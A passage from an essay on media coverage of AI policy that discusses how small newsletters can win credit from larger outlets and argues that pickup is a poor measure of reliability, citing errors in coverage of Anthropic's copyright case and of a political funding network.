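When sources give the same material to several reporters, two outlets may publish within a day of each other, each believing it was first. An editor may hesitate to credit a newsletter whose donors have a strong interest in AI policy, because a careful article might then have to explain who the donors are.

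Newsletters can make credit more likely by asking for it clearly. CalMatters, which says hundreds of publications republish its articles, lets anyone do so for free if they name the author at the top and say where the article first appeared. A newsletter could offer the same terms, publish its documents with the story, and send both to reporters who cover the subject. This would help most with outlets that want the whole article, but it wouldn't oblige an outlet to credit a fact it had confirmed for itself.

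### Why pickup is a poor measure

A larger outlet can repeat a finding without checking it, and can make mistakes of its own. Nolan's Fortune article reported that Anthropic could owe $1.05 trillion if a jury found that it had wilfully pirated six million books, but the legal maximum for that many books is $900 billion. The article also said that damages of $1 billion to $3 billion could "far exceed" Anthropic's annual revenue of $4 billion.

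Nolan added a useful comment from Luke McDonagh, a law professor at the London School of Economics, who told her that the case was unlikely to bankrupt Anthropic because the company was worth at least $60 billion and the Trump administration wouldn't want to lose it. Lovely had pointed out that judges often cut large awards, but he cited no named expert who argued that Anthropic would survive. Readers of both articles would have understood the risk better than readers of only one.

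Mistakes can also grow when campaign groups take up a news story. When The Tech Oversight Project publicised WIRED's findings about Build American AI, it called the network "OpenAI, Palantir, and Andreessen Horowitz-funded". The election filings list Greg Brockman and his wife as donors, not OpenAI.

Larger outlets may ignore accurate stories. The payments in the American Resolve article were listed in public tax returns, but they concerned a small, little-known nonprofit. The copyright story had a famous company, a trillion-dollar figure and a threat of ruin, so several outlets wanted it. Pickup alone is therefore a poor way to judge which article was more reliable, since it reflects the popularity of the subject.

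Companies and political groups can dismiss a story by pointing out that larger outlets haven't picked it up. When Transformer asked Innovation Council Action why its PAC had closed, a spokesperson blamed people who "keep failing to shop this lame story to other more reputable publications". But nobody had offered the story to Transformer, whose reporter had checked the election commission's website out of curiosity.
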